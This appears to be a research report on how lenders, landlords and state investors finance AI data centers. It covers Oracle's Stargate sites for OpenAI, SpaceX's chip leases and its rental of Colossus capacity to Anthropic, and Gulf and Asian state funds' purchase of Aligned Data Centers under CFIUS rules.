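The extra half point of interest probably compensates investors for construction risk and the thin margin between the rent and the debt payments. The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world's biggest bond fund* attributes the higher rate to investors lending against a single facility instead of Oracle's creditworthiness. That can't be the whole explanation, because Oracle guarantees the rent, and KBRA's rating for the bonds matches S&P's BBB rating for Oracle.

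The article also reports that American banks pulled back from the deal because they doubted that demand for AI infrastructure would last. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo still helped sell the bonds for fees, but PIMCO and the other buyers took on most of the long-term risk.

These borrowing costs are small for the companies using the site. OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over five years for 4.5 GW, or about $13 billion a year per gigawatt. An additional percentage point on the Michigan bonds would cost $140 million a year, around 1% of a one-gigawatt site's revenue at that price. Even the 4.5-point spreads that analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported on some Oracle-linked projects in January would be affordable. Higher interest rates are therefore unlikely to stop a site. Lenders have much more power when they refuse to lend or insist that Oracle keep paying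 rent whatever happens to OpenAI.

The local tax break affected the site's cost more than the bond premium did. *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask* (Gardner, 2026) puts the tax break at $147 million a year, about twice the $73 million bond premium. A court judgment required the township to grant the break, and the trustees agreed to the full amount in July.

### Whether the site ran late

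The first known delay came in September 2025, when the township rejected the rezoning. Blackstone paused its talks until the developer and the township reached an agreement that autumn. The financing then took until April 2026, but construction started before then. Related Digital said in December that full construction would begin in the first quarter of 2026, and The Star's *Related Digital secures financing for $16 billion Oracle data center in Michigan* (2026) gives February as the start. KBRA gives November 2025, probably because it counts earlier site work.

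The investors' hesitation therefore delayed the long-term financing, but it did not clearly delay the buildings. KBRA expects the contractor to finish them in stages between December 2026 and January 2028. In June, Oracle (2026) said the project was on schedule and the first data center building was "nearing completion". Satellite images had shown foundation work in March, so Oracle may have meant the building's shell.

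Abilene ran late, though there is no sign that lenders caused the delay. Crusoe had expected to power the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and the other six in mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that the second building was not fully operational until late December 2025. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings by September 2026.

### The expansion that went to Microsoft

OpenAI and Oracle had also discussed expanding the Abilene campus from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW. They dropped the plan in March 2026 after negotiations dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, said the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere.

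Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* covers another explanation, from The Information, that power for the expansion was about a year away and Nvidia would be selling much better chips by then. This is a good reason not to order current chips for the site, but OpenAI could have waited and installed the new ones. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", but its rebuttal defended the existing campus and didn't address the expansion lease.

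Nvidia reportedly paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and approached Meta about leasing the space, to keep AMD's chips off the site. Microsoft took the site instead. Crusoe announced two new buildings for Microsoft on March 27, three weeks after Bloomberg's report (O'Brien 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that the buildings will have 672 MW of computing power by late 2027, with Microsoft as owner and likely user of the chips.

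Financing may therefore have moved this capacity from OpenAI to Microsoft. This is the best evidence that financing can affect where a lab builds, though it isn't conclusive, because OpenAI had other reasons to leave. Crusoe still got its expansion, so the main effect was on which company would use the compute.

### What the lenders left to Oracle and OpenAI

In these disputes, investors argued over Oracle's debt, the rent and the risk of delay, not over AI models. KBRA's account of the Michigan leases includes no condition on what OpenAI trains there, how it tests its models or when it releases them. The leases are private, but an undisclosed condition of this kind seems as unlikely here as in CoreWeave's loans.

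The owners of the Michigan site don't choose who uses its buildings. Oracle needs their written consent to transfer a lease to an outside company, but it can sublet without it unless the subtenant is an affiliate of the owners. Oracle could probably replace OpenAI with another AI lab without the bondholders having any say.

Lenders can still affect the pace of a lab's work. If nobody had funded the Michigan site, OpenAI would have lacked more than a fifth of the 4.5 GW it had ordered from Oracle, at least until Oracle found another site. That could have delayed a training run or limited how many people could use a new model. A lender could cause either problem without caring about AI safety, and it would affect a careful lab as much as a reckless one.

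### Stargate in late 2026

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed seven American sites in April, with over 9 GW of planned capacity. The table adds more recent news where available. Capacity here includes power for cooling and other equipment.

| Site | Developer | Expected chip owner | Planned capacity | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW | Six of eight buildings delivered by September |
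| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | First chips due within weeks, as of November |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK | Oracle | 2.2 GW | Under construction |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy (SoftBank) | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | First building due in October |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Foundation work in early 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | First completion due in December |
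| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared in early 2026 |

Six buildings at Abilene provide 618 MW of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were operational by November 1, which would bring the total to 824 MW, but Oracle still described the campus as "nearly complete" later that month. At Shackelford, the power supply was a bigger obstacle than financing. The first permit for gas engines, held by the power company VoltaGrid, covered less than half the power the campus needs. Texas did not approve a much larger plant until November, Thomas (2026) reports in the Cleanview newsletter.

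SoftBank and MGX are less prominent as owners than the original announcement suggested. Crusoe named neither as a joint venture partner at Abilene, and Paul Hastings named neither as an owner in Michigan. O'Brien describes SoftBank as an investment partner at Abilene, but heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported in 2025 that the Oracle sites apparently sat outside the Stargate joint venture. SoftBank has become more important as a landlord. In August, OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus, larger than the seven sites in the table combined, from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

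### Lending to OpenAI through Oracle

Barbuscia, Mutua and Wong report in *Oracle data centre US$16 bil financing gets over the line* that lenders have provided $38 billion for Oracle's sites in Texas and Wisconsin and $18 billion for its site in New Mexico. With Michigan's bonds, the total is $70 billion. In Michigan, and probably at the other sites, the lenders depend on OpenAI only indirectly, because Oracle owes the rent whether or not OpenAI pays. KBRA warns that it could lower the rating on the Michigan bonds if Oracle's credit weakens.

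Oracle's leases last much longer than its contract with OpenAI. By November 2025, Oracle had committed to $248 billion of leases, mostly for data centers, with terms of 15 to 19 years (TechRadar's *Oracle reportedly signs major huge cloud data center deals*), while OpenAI had committed to five years. In Michigan, the owners pay only interest for the first six years, about $1.05 billion a year. If they then repay the principal over 13 years in equal payments, they will pay about $1.7 billion a year. OpenAI's five years could end around 2032 or 2033, depending on when each building opens. The owners would then still owe at least $13 billion, which Oracle's rent would have to cover whether or not OpenAI stayed.

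Oracle's equipment would be at risk too. The township now values the whole project at $43 billion, according to WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026). Subtracting the $16 billion that paid for the campus leaves about $27 billion, presumably mostly for Oracle's chips. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would have to find another customer for the chips while still owing rent on the buildings. The bondholders would be at risk only if Oracle failed as well. They could then take over the campus, but probably not the chips.

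This puts a heavy burden on Oracle's finances. In the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, its capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations by $23.7 billion, and it expected to raise about $40 billion over the following year (TechRepublic's *Oracle’s AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines*). S&P and Moody's had negative outlooks on its credit rating in April.

Dina (2026) reports in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that Oracle raised $20 billion in November and declared the contract fully funded. The money came from selling shares and bonds, and the plan also relies on financing from suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Oracle was saying that it can afford to build what it promised. OpenAI still has to find the $300 billion to pay for it, and if it can't,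 Oracle's shareholders would take the first losses.

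## xAI's Colossus sites: investors' chips and a competitor as customer

Anthropic rents hundreds of thousands of chips from a competitor, whereas Oracle, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI, does not compete with it to build frontier models. Anthropic's supplier is SpaceX, which merged in February 2026 with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models. The chips are at xAI's two Memphis data center sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Investment funds own some of the chips xAI uses, so both SpaceX and those funds could in principle cut off part of Anthropic's compute.

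### The plan to lease chips for Colossus 2

xAI wanted to own most of its data centers but couldn't pay for them alone. In 2025 it turned to Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, has close ties to Musk. The Wall Street Journal first reported talks about up to $12 billion of debt. Some lenders wanted repayment within three years and a cap on the amount, according to Outlook Business' *xAI in Talks with Valor Equity for $12 B*.

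By October the plan had grown to $20 billion, with $7.5 billion of equity and $12.5 billion of debt. A special purpose vehicle would buy Nvidia chips for Colossus 2 and lease them to xAI, which could buy them when the lease ended. *Musk's xAI pursuing $20 billion Nvidia chips lease deal* (2025) reported that Nvidia would contribute up to $2 billion. Verdict reports a five-year lease and names Apollo and Diameter Capital Partners among the investors. The lenders would have a claim on the chips but not on xAI's other assets.

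Apollo later announced that a Valor fund had bought $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 chips, and leased it to an xAI subsidiary. Apollo's funds led $3.5 billion of the financing, and Nvidia invested in the Valor fund as a limited partner, according to tEDmag's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*. The lease is "triple net", so xAI also pays for insurance, taxes and maintenance.

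If the other $1.9 billion was equity, investors put in about 35% of the price. Equity made up only 2% of Anthropic's June chip vehicle, but Broadcom guaranteed most of that vehicle's debt. No supplier appears to have guaranteed xAI's rent, so Apollo presumably wanted the deal to include more equity.

This financing is easily confused with xAI's own funding round, which also came to $20 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) lists Nvidia and Valor among the investors in that round. xAI didn't disclose how much of the round was debt, so some of the same money may appear in both totals.

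### Three leases and a new guarantor

According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a June 2026 version of the registration statement for its share offering, an xAI subsidiary has three equipment leases with Valor. Payments over the life of the leases come to $7.0 billion, $6.6 billion and $6.6 billion, a total of $20.2 billion. The third, a five-year lease, dates from April 24, after the merger.

The subsidiaries paid $885 million in 2025 and another $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026. Equal monthly payments over five years on the first two leases would have totaled only about $0.9 billion in those four months. Either the leases require larger payments early on, or the third one began with a big payment. Larger early payments would suit lenders who worry about how quickly chips lose value.

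Valor's financing was expensive. Assuming a five-year lease with equal monthly payments, the implied interest rate would be 10.6% if the first lease covers the $5.4 billion purchase, or 8.4% if the second does. Larger early payments would raise either rate. xAI's own secured notes cost 12.5%, according to JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall*, so leasing may still have been cheaper.

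The merger may have given Valor and its lenders a much stronger guarantor. SpaceX disclosed that it or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the lease payments, and a guarantee from SpaceX itself would be worth far more than one from a subsidiary with few assets. Even a guarantee from SpaceX wouldn't give Valor any say over how xAI uses the chips as long as xAI keeps paying.

The merger also put Gracias on both sides of the leases. He runs Valor and sits on SpaceX's board, and Valor's entities held 7.3% of SpaceX's Class A shares before the offering. At Fortune's (2026) $1.8 trillion valuation of SpaceX, that stake would be worth roughly $70 billion, about four times the rent still due to Valor at the end of April. Valor would therefore have good reason to tolerate a missed payment, though Apollo's funds might be less patient.

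SpaceX treated some of these deals as "failed" sale-leasebacks, according to World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments*. In a sale-leaseback, a company sells an asset and rents it back. The deal does not count as a sale if the seller keeps too much control of the asset, often through an option to buy it back. The seller then keeps the asset on its books and records the buyer's money as a loan.

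JBizNews reports that SpaceX recorded about $9 billion of debt to Valor for this reason. Meta kept the debt for Hyperion off its balance sheet, but SpaceX couldn't do the same with the debt for these chips. SpaceX therefore looks like the owner in its accounts, even though Valor's funds probably hold legal title.

### Why SpaceX rented to Anthropic

Anthropic made the deal because it was short of capacity, and SpaceX because it had capacity it wasn't using well. *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* (Ji, 2026) reported that Anthropic's main services had been available only about 99.1% of the time, equivalent to almost 80 hours of downtime a year. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Anthropic could use the site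 for separate work without making it part of a larger cluster.

The contract, dated May 3, 2026, first covered all of Colossus 1, which has over 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic soon added capacity at Colossus 2, according to a post by its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, described in Verdict. By June, SpaceX put the total at about 325,000 chips.

Willison (2026) quotes the main terms from SpaceX's registration statement. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, though SpaceX's final prospectus added that neither could give notice during the first three months.

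Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the value over the full term, but the firm commitment was for about six months (three months plus 90 days), or at most $7.5 billion. Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease.

The companies have since expanded the deal. In September, 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that a draft of Anthropic's prospectus valued the deal at up to $84.5 billion. The table uses Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) to compare SpaceX's June terms with those in the prospectus Anthropic published in October.

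| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if it runs to the end | $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| First chance to give notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027, for two agreements |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and end of May 2027 |

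Anthropic expects to have all the capacity in December. From then until the earliest exit dates, it will owe between $12 billion and $19 billion, depending on how the fee is split between the two agreements. Any payments after those dates depend on both companies choosing to continue.

### Whose chips Anthropic uses

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, writes that SpaceX owns the chips behind the contract. That matches SpaceX's accounts, but SpaceX may not legally own every chip, because Valor planned to buy chips for Colossus 2, and Anthropic uses part of that site. Anthropic's October expansion probably also relies on Colossus 2, since the company was already renting all of Colossus 1.

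SpaceX could still be serving Anthropic without using Valor's chips. If each GB200 chip costs $50,000 including its share of the rack, and Valor made three purchases of $5.4 billion each, it would have bought around 320,000 chips, while Musk wants more than a million at Colossus 2 by the end of 2026. Neither company has published a list that matches chips to customers.

Anthropic decides which models to train or run on the capacity it rents. SpaceX operates the sites and uses other parts of them for Grok. If Anthropic leaves, SpaceX still owes rent to Valor, so SpaceX may be relying partly on a customer that can leave in three months to meet a five-year obligation. SpaceX's shareholders would be the first to bear the loss of Anthropic's payments. Valor's investors and lenders would lose money only if the guarantor also failed to pay and the chips fetched too little to cover the shortfall.

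### Ninety days' notice or a default

A lender normally can't act until the borrower defaults, as with the CoreWeave loans. If SpaceX missed its rent, Valor could presumably call on the guarantee first, and even then it would probably rather negotiate than take back the chips.

Once the initial periods end, SpaceX can give notice even if Anthropic has done nothing wrong. It could do so because it wants the chips for Grok, because another customer offers more, or because Anthropic has become too strong a competitor. In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, SpaceX described this as a right that either company could use "without adverse contractual consequences". According to Cape Fear Advisors, Musk wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's".

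Ninety days is very little time to replace this much compute. Anthropic's June vehicle needed about a year to take delivery of most of its racks, even with the money already committed. Anthropic could try to rent from another company, but it would have to find one with spare chips.

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, including $5.0 billion under short-term commitments, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX received almost exactly $5.0 billion that quarter from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If these are the same payments, SpaceX accounted for about half of Anthropic's compute spending. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's compute capacity would be smaller, because Anthropic pays significantly more for short-term compute.

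Anthropic earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar of compute that quarter. At that rate, $3.1 billion of compute a month supports about $5.3 billion of revenue. Anthropic would probably lose less than this, given the higher price of SpaceX's chips. It would also save the rent, and it could cut research before it cut service to customers. A lab making such cuts might delay its next model or reduce its safety research along with everything else.

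The same customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, so ending the contract would hurt SpaceX too. It would hurt much less if SpaceX could quickly find another tenant, and SpaceX told the regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". The company had a reason to play down its dependence, because it was arguing that it didn't have to publish the contracts. But there is evidence of other demand. Reflection AI, another AI developer, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Musk said in November that Google wanted more capacity (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

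Google already pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, Fortune reports. That is about $8,400 per chip, compared with $3,800 under Anthropic's June terms. Colossus 1 includes older chips, which probably explains much of the difference. Still, SpaceX could threaten to leave and ask Anthropic for a higher price.

While compute is scarce, the operator's right to end the contract matters more to a frontier lab than a lender's right to seize chips. The operator can use this right even if no one has defaulted, and an operator that competes with the lab may gain from using it. SpaceX doesn't appear to have used the right to influence Anthropic's models or safety practices, but having it would give SpaceX leverage in any dispute.

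In a glut of compute, SpaceX would want to keep Anthropic's rent, and Anthropic could threaten to leave unless the price fell. Lenders would matter more because more of their borrowers would be in trouble. Google can also leave from 2027, Kowalski reports, so SpaceX could lose both large customers within a few months while still owing rent to Valor.

Lenders also affect the strength of SpaceX's position. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity of its own, but $213.8 billion of its commitments are cancelable or depend on conditions such as a supplier raising money. It expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027, months after SpaceX can first leave their contract. If lenders refuse to fund the replacements, Anthropic will need SpaceX for longer.

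Musk argued on October 25 that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies that depend on AI data centers. He had an interest in saying so, and Anthropic's financiers announced their $63 billion chip deal the next day.

Anthropic could also lose capacity even if neither company ends the contract. In July, 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* reported that a lawsuit had asked a court to shut down the gas turbines that power Colossus 2 because SpaceX allegedly lacked the necessary permits.

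### What the contracts leave undisclosed

SpaceX has disclosed that Anthropic keeps ownership of its content, AI models and data, so ending the contract wouldn't give SpaceX any right to Claude, Anthropic's model. The disclosure doesn't cover how much SpaceX can learn about Anthropic's work from running the machines. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "gain insight" into its business and put their own compute needs first. The same worry seems reasonable with SpaceX.

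SpaceX didn't file the contracts themselves, so any restrictions on what Anthropic may train or on passing capacity to others remain private. SpaceX's agreements with Valor include subleases and access agreements as well as equipment leases, so the companies evidently planned for someone other than the original tenant to use some of the equipment. SpaceX doesn't name the subtenants.

It is also unclear whether Valor or Apollo had to approve Anthropic as a customer. Apollo's announcement described its chips as supporting the training of Grok, and equipment leases often require the lessee to get the owner's consent before subletting. If Anthropic does use Valor's chips, it would want the lenders to promise that it could keep using them after a SpaceX default as long as it kept paying. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has disclosed such a promise.

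## State funds from the Gulf and Asia as owners of American data centers

American investment firms lead the group that leases chips to xAI. Foreign governments have bought into Aligned Data Centers, a Dallas landlord that builds and runs data centers for hyperscalers, neoclouds and other businesses. In July 2026, a group backed by state investors from Abu Dhabi, Kuwait and Singapore bought the whole company at a valuation of about $40 billion. These investors put money into the same campuses but probably have very different rights over them.

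### Who bought Aligned

Three buyers agreed to the deal in October 2025, according to Aligned Data Centers' *AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP)* (2025):

- Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), the infrastructure arm of the American asset manager BlackRock
- MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that specializes in AI
- The AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), which BlackRock, GIP, MGX, Microsoft and Nvidia set up in September 2024

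AIP, MGX and GIP bought all of Aligned's equity from infrastructure funds run by the Australian firm Macquarie and from Macquarie's co-investors. The buyers are linked, since GIP and MGX helped found AIP and also invested in their own names. Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025) describes GIP as the leader of the group, with MGX investing alongside it. BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, chairs AIP, and MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, is its vice chairman.

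The Kuwait Investment Authority and Singapore's Temasek are among AIP's "financial anchor investors". Anchor investors commit large sums early, which helps a fund attract others. Kuwait probably has a second, more direct stake. The law firm Milbank (2026) advised Wren House, the Kuwaiti authority's direct infrastructure arm, on the Aligned purchase. An investor with money only in AIP wouldn't normally need its own lawyers when AIP buys a company.

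The $40 billion is an enterprise value, which includes debt as well as equity, so the buyers paid less than that for the equity. Aligned had raised $5 billion of equity and more than $7 billion of debt commitments in January 2025, according to CommercialSearch's *AI Consortium to Acquire Aligned Data Centers in $40B Deal*. If it had borrowed $7 billion and had no other debt or spare cash, the equity would have cost about $33 billion.

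When the sale closed on July 21, 2026, Aligned had 51 campuses and more than 6.4 GW of capacity, up from 50 campuses and 5 GW when the buyers announced the deal. Most of its main locations are in the United States, with others in Brazil, Mexico and Chile. Much of the 6.4 GW probably doesn't exist yet, because Aligned's total includes planned capacity. The buyers' $40 billion valuation works out to around $6.3 million per megawatt, while the debt alone at Lake Mariner comes to $8.5 million per megawatt.

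Aligned Data Centers (2026) announced at the closing that its owners had committed another $5 billion for expansion. AIP's target is $30 billion of equity and up to $100 billion of total investment including debt. At that ratio of equity to total investment, $5 billion of equity would support about $17 billion of construction, or roughly 1 GW at the cost per megawatt of the first two buildings at Abilene.

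The buyers had expected to close the purchase in the first half of 2026, subject to regulatory approvals, but closed three weeks late. Brazil approved the purchase in January, according to BNamericas' *Brazil greenlights US$40bn Aligned Data Centers deal* (2026). Aligned named no American regulator when it announced the closing.

Aligned and its subsidiaries presumably still hold title to the campuses, the same managers run the company, and tenants still decide what runs on the servers. The state investors are part-owners, so they and the other owners bear losses before the lenders, whose loans include a $2.58 billion credit facility.

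### MGX, Kuwait and Singapore

MGX is about two years old and has close ties to the top of the Abu Dhabi government. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the president's brother, as Dina (2026) reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. Its founding partners are Mubadala, a state fund worth $385 billion, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it invests in the labs that need compute as well as in a data center company.

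MGX's first fund raised about $49 billion, much of it from outside Abu Dhabi. Its investors include other state funds in the region and pension funds. Nagraj (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* that the fund attracted interest from North America, Asia and Europe as well as the Gulf. Abu Dhabi used to invest mainly its own oil wealth. Even if it supplied only a fifth of a fund like this, MGX would still choose where all the money went.

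The Kuwait Investment Authority usually invests alongside companies that run the business. TradeArabia's *Kuwait fund joins NVIDIA, KKR and Vistra to launch $10bn AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in June 2026 it joined Nvidia, the investment firm KKR and the power company Vistra to launch Helix Digital Infrastructure. Together, the backers committed more than $10 billion over the long term. Nvidia sells chips, Vistra sells electricity and KKR manages investments, so Kuwait's main contribution is presumably money, but helping to launch a company usually brings more influence than buying into an existing fund.

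Singapore has two large state investors. Temasek owns the portfolio it manages, while GIC manages reserves for the government. AIP names Temasek as an anchor investor but does not name GIC among its backers. Temasek has dealt with American security reviews before, since one of its companies bought control of the fiber network operator Global Crossing in 2003.

Many state funds invest abroad simply to earn a return on national savings. A data center with a long lease suits them for the same reasons it suits a life insurer. MGX wants a return too, but it also aims to speed up the development and adoption of AI, and Abu Dhabi wants advanced computing at home. In July 2026, the US Commerce Department promised to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX's chips and servers bound for the UAE, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). In *Statement by Ambassador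 Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026), the UAE's ambassador credited decades of cooperation in "technology, security, trade and investment" for the country's better export status.

That doesn't show MGX bought into Aligned to get chips. But an investor with both aims may accept a lower return if the deal improves its access to technology or its relationship with Washington. Kuwait and Singapore could have similar motives, though their roles in AIP look more like ordinary financial investments.

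### Three ways to hold a stake

A state fund's contract affects what the fund can learn and decide more than the size of its investment does. The table lists the usual rights, which the parties can change, and a best guess at who holds them at Aligned.

| | Limited partner | Co-investor with a board seat | Controlling owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it owns | A share of a fund | A direct minority stake in the company | Most of the votes, or enough other rights to direct the company |
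| Information | Regular reports on the fund's results and holdings | Board papers, including budgets, big contracts and construction plans | Nearly everything the company knows |
| Votes | A few questions about the fund itself, such as extending its life | One vote on the board, often with a veto over a sale or large new debts | Chooses most directors and, through them, the chief executive |
| At Aligned | Probably Temasek | Possibly MGX and Kuwait | Probably GIP, alone or with its partners |

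Suppose the buyers of a company like Aligned put in $30 billion of equity. An American manager's fund supplies $20 billion and gets most of the board seats. One state fund provides $3 billion of that $20 billion as a limited partner. A second state fund invests $3 billion directly in the company and gets one of nine board seats. Each state fund has a 10% interest in the company.

If the company's value then falls by $10 billion, each state fund loses $1 billion. The limited partner might learn why from a quarterly report. The co-investor would probably have learned of the problem earlier from the board papers and voted on how to respond, although the American manager could outvote it.

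The co-investor's position would be much stronger if it had also negotiated a veto over very large leases, because it could then stop the company from renting a new campus to a particular lab. It still couldn't tell an existing tenant what to train. The announcements of the Aligned deal don't include each buyer's share or veto rights, so it is unclear whether MGX has such a veto.

### When CFIUS can review a stake

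CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks, has two main grounds for reviewing a stake in an American company. One is that the deal could give a foreign person control of a US business, under the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). A large minority stake can be enough for control if it comes with certain veto rights.

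CFIUS can also review some investments that don't bring control, including small stakes. To qualify, the investment must give the investor access to certain information, a board or observer seat, or a part in important decisions. The company must also work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Foreign Minority Investors Beware* explains.

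Under the second ground, the government's list of critical infrastructure has an entry for data centers that covers only those at the landing points of submarine cables, according to Proskauer's *Appendix A of 31 CFR 800*. A campus outside Dallas wouldn't meet that description, however many AI chips it held. It might qualify another way, for instance if the company handled sensitive personal data, but a landlord that supplies space, power and cooling may not handle its tenants' data.

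So a foreign state fund could perhaps take a board seat at an inland AI data center company without giving CFIUS grounds for a review, as long as the seat and its other rights fell short of control. That seems like a strange result. The 2020 rules predate the rush to build campuses for frontier labs, and a campus that serves one of those labs now matters far more to national security than many of the cable sites on the list. (CFIUS has separate rules for property near military bases and other sensitive places, which could cover some campuses.)

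Limited partners get an explicit exemption. A foreign partner can even sit on a fund's advisory board without bringing its indirect stake under the second ground, according to eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds*, if:

- the general partner, which manages the fund, has sole charge of it and isn't foreign
- neither the partner nor the advisory board can control the fund's investments or its decisions about the companies it owns
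- the partner can't choose, dismiss or set the pay of the general partner on its own
- the partner gets no important nonpublic technical information, no board or observer seat at the company and no part in its major decisions

A limited partner can usually vote to waive a conflict of interest without losing the exemption. CFIUS would count such a waiver as control only in "extraordinary circumstances".

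The exemption depends on who runs the fund and what the partner is allowed to do, so the source of the money can matter little. If Kuwait invests through a BlackRock fund and stays passive, its stake can be exempt. But CFIUS would look at MGX if an American pension fund invested through it, because a foreign manager would be making the decisions.

When CFIUS reviews a fund's deal for some other reason, it can ask about every investor in the fund, including passive ones. It often used to accept a summary of the limited partners, especially those with less than 5% of the American company. In 2023 it warned fund managers that it might ask for full details even on passive investors, according to the law firm Covington (2023). A state fund can therefore be exempt from review as an investor and still appear in the review of someone else's purchase.

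CFIUS keeps its reviews confidential, but the buyers of Aligned very likely asked for clearance. MGX bought in its own name, so it couldn't rely on being a limited partner in an American fund. CFIUS can also open a review after a deal has closed, which is a serious risk for buyers spending tens of billions of dollars. Milbank's team for Wren House included two lawyers from its national security practice, so the investors may have expected a review.

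### A faster review for allied investors

In February 2025, President Trump's America First Investment Policy called for a "fast track" for investors from allied and partner countries. The policy expressly includes sovereign funds, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but investors must avoid partnering with America's adversaries.

The Treasury Department responded in May 2025 by announcing the Known Investor Program, which lets a foreign investor give CFIUS detailed information about itself before it has a deal to file. When the investor later files a deal, CFIUS already knows much of what it needs about the buyer and can concentrate on the purchase. The pilot version uses a voluntary, confidential questionnaire that is longer than the one in an ordinary filing. CFIUS offered it to a sample of its most frequent filers from different countries.

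In February 2026, the Treasury Department published proposed criteria for joining the CFIUS Known Investor Program. The criteria focus on an investor's record with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or adversary countries. They don't limit the program to particular countries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). The criteria could favor a large state fund, which makes enough deals to build a record. A fund with many outside investors could find it harder to qualify, since each of them might have ties that CFIUS wants to check.

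Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that the program was still a pilot in September and that the Treasury official in charge expected it to start in 2027. Its main benefit is speed; it doesn't exempt anyone from review or change which deals CFIUS can look at. Speed can be worth a lot in an auction. The Aligned sale took nine months to close, and whatever caused the wait, a seller might accept a slightly lower price from a buyer who could finish in three.

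### How much control the money brings

The first argument for strict review is that it can be hard to know who is behind an investment. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that even money from an ally can give an adversary indirect access to strategic assets. CFIUS once flagged a German pharmaceutical company's plan to buy another German company because the buyer belonged to a Chinese investment firm and the target had operations in the United States.

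A data center's owner also has information and access that a foreign government could use. It knows which customers are renting more space and when their halls will open. It may also know how much power each hall uses, which could reveal that a lab has started a large training run. The owner hires the guards and maintenance contractors. None of this lets it copy a model from a tenant's servers, but physical access would make an attempt easier.

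These concerns are more serious with MGX than with a typical state fund, because the UAE's national security adviser chairs it and it has stakes in three competing American labs. If its representatives saw Aligned's board papers, they might also learn about the plans of those labs' rivals. The UAE is a close American partner but is also trying to build a major AI industry of its own.

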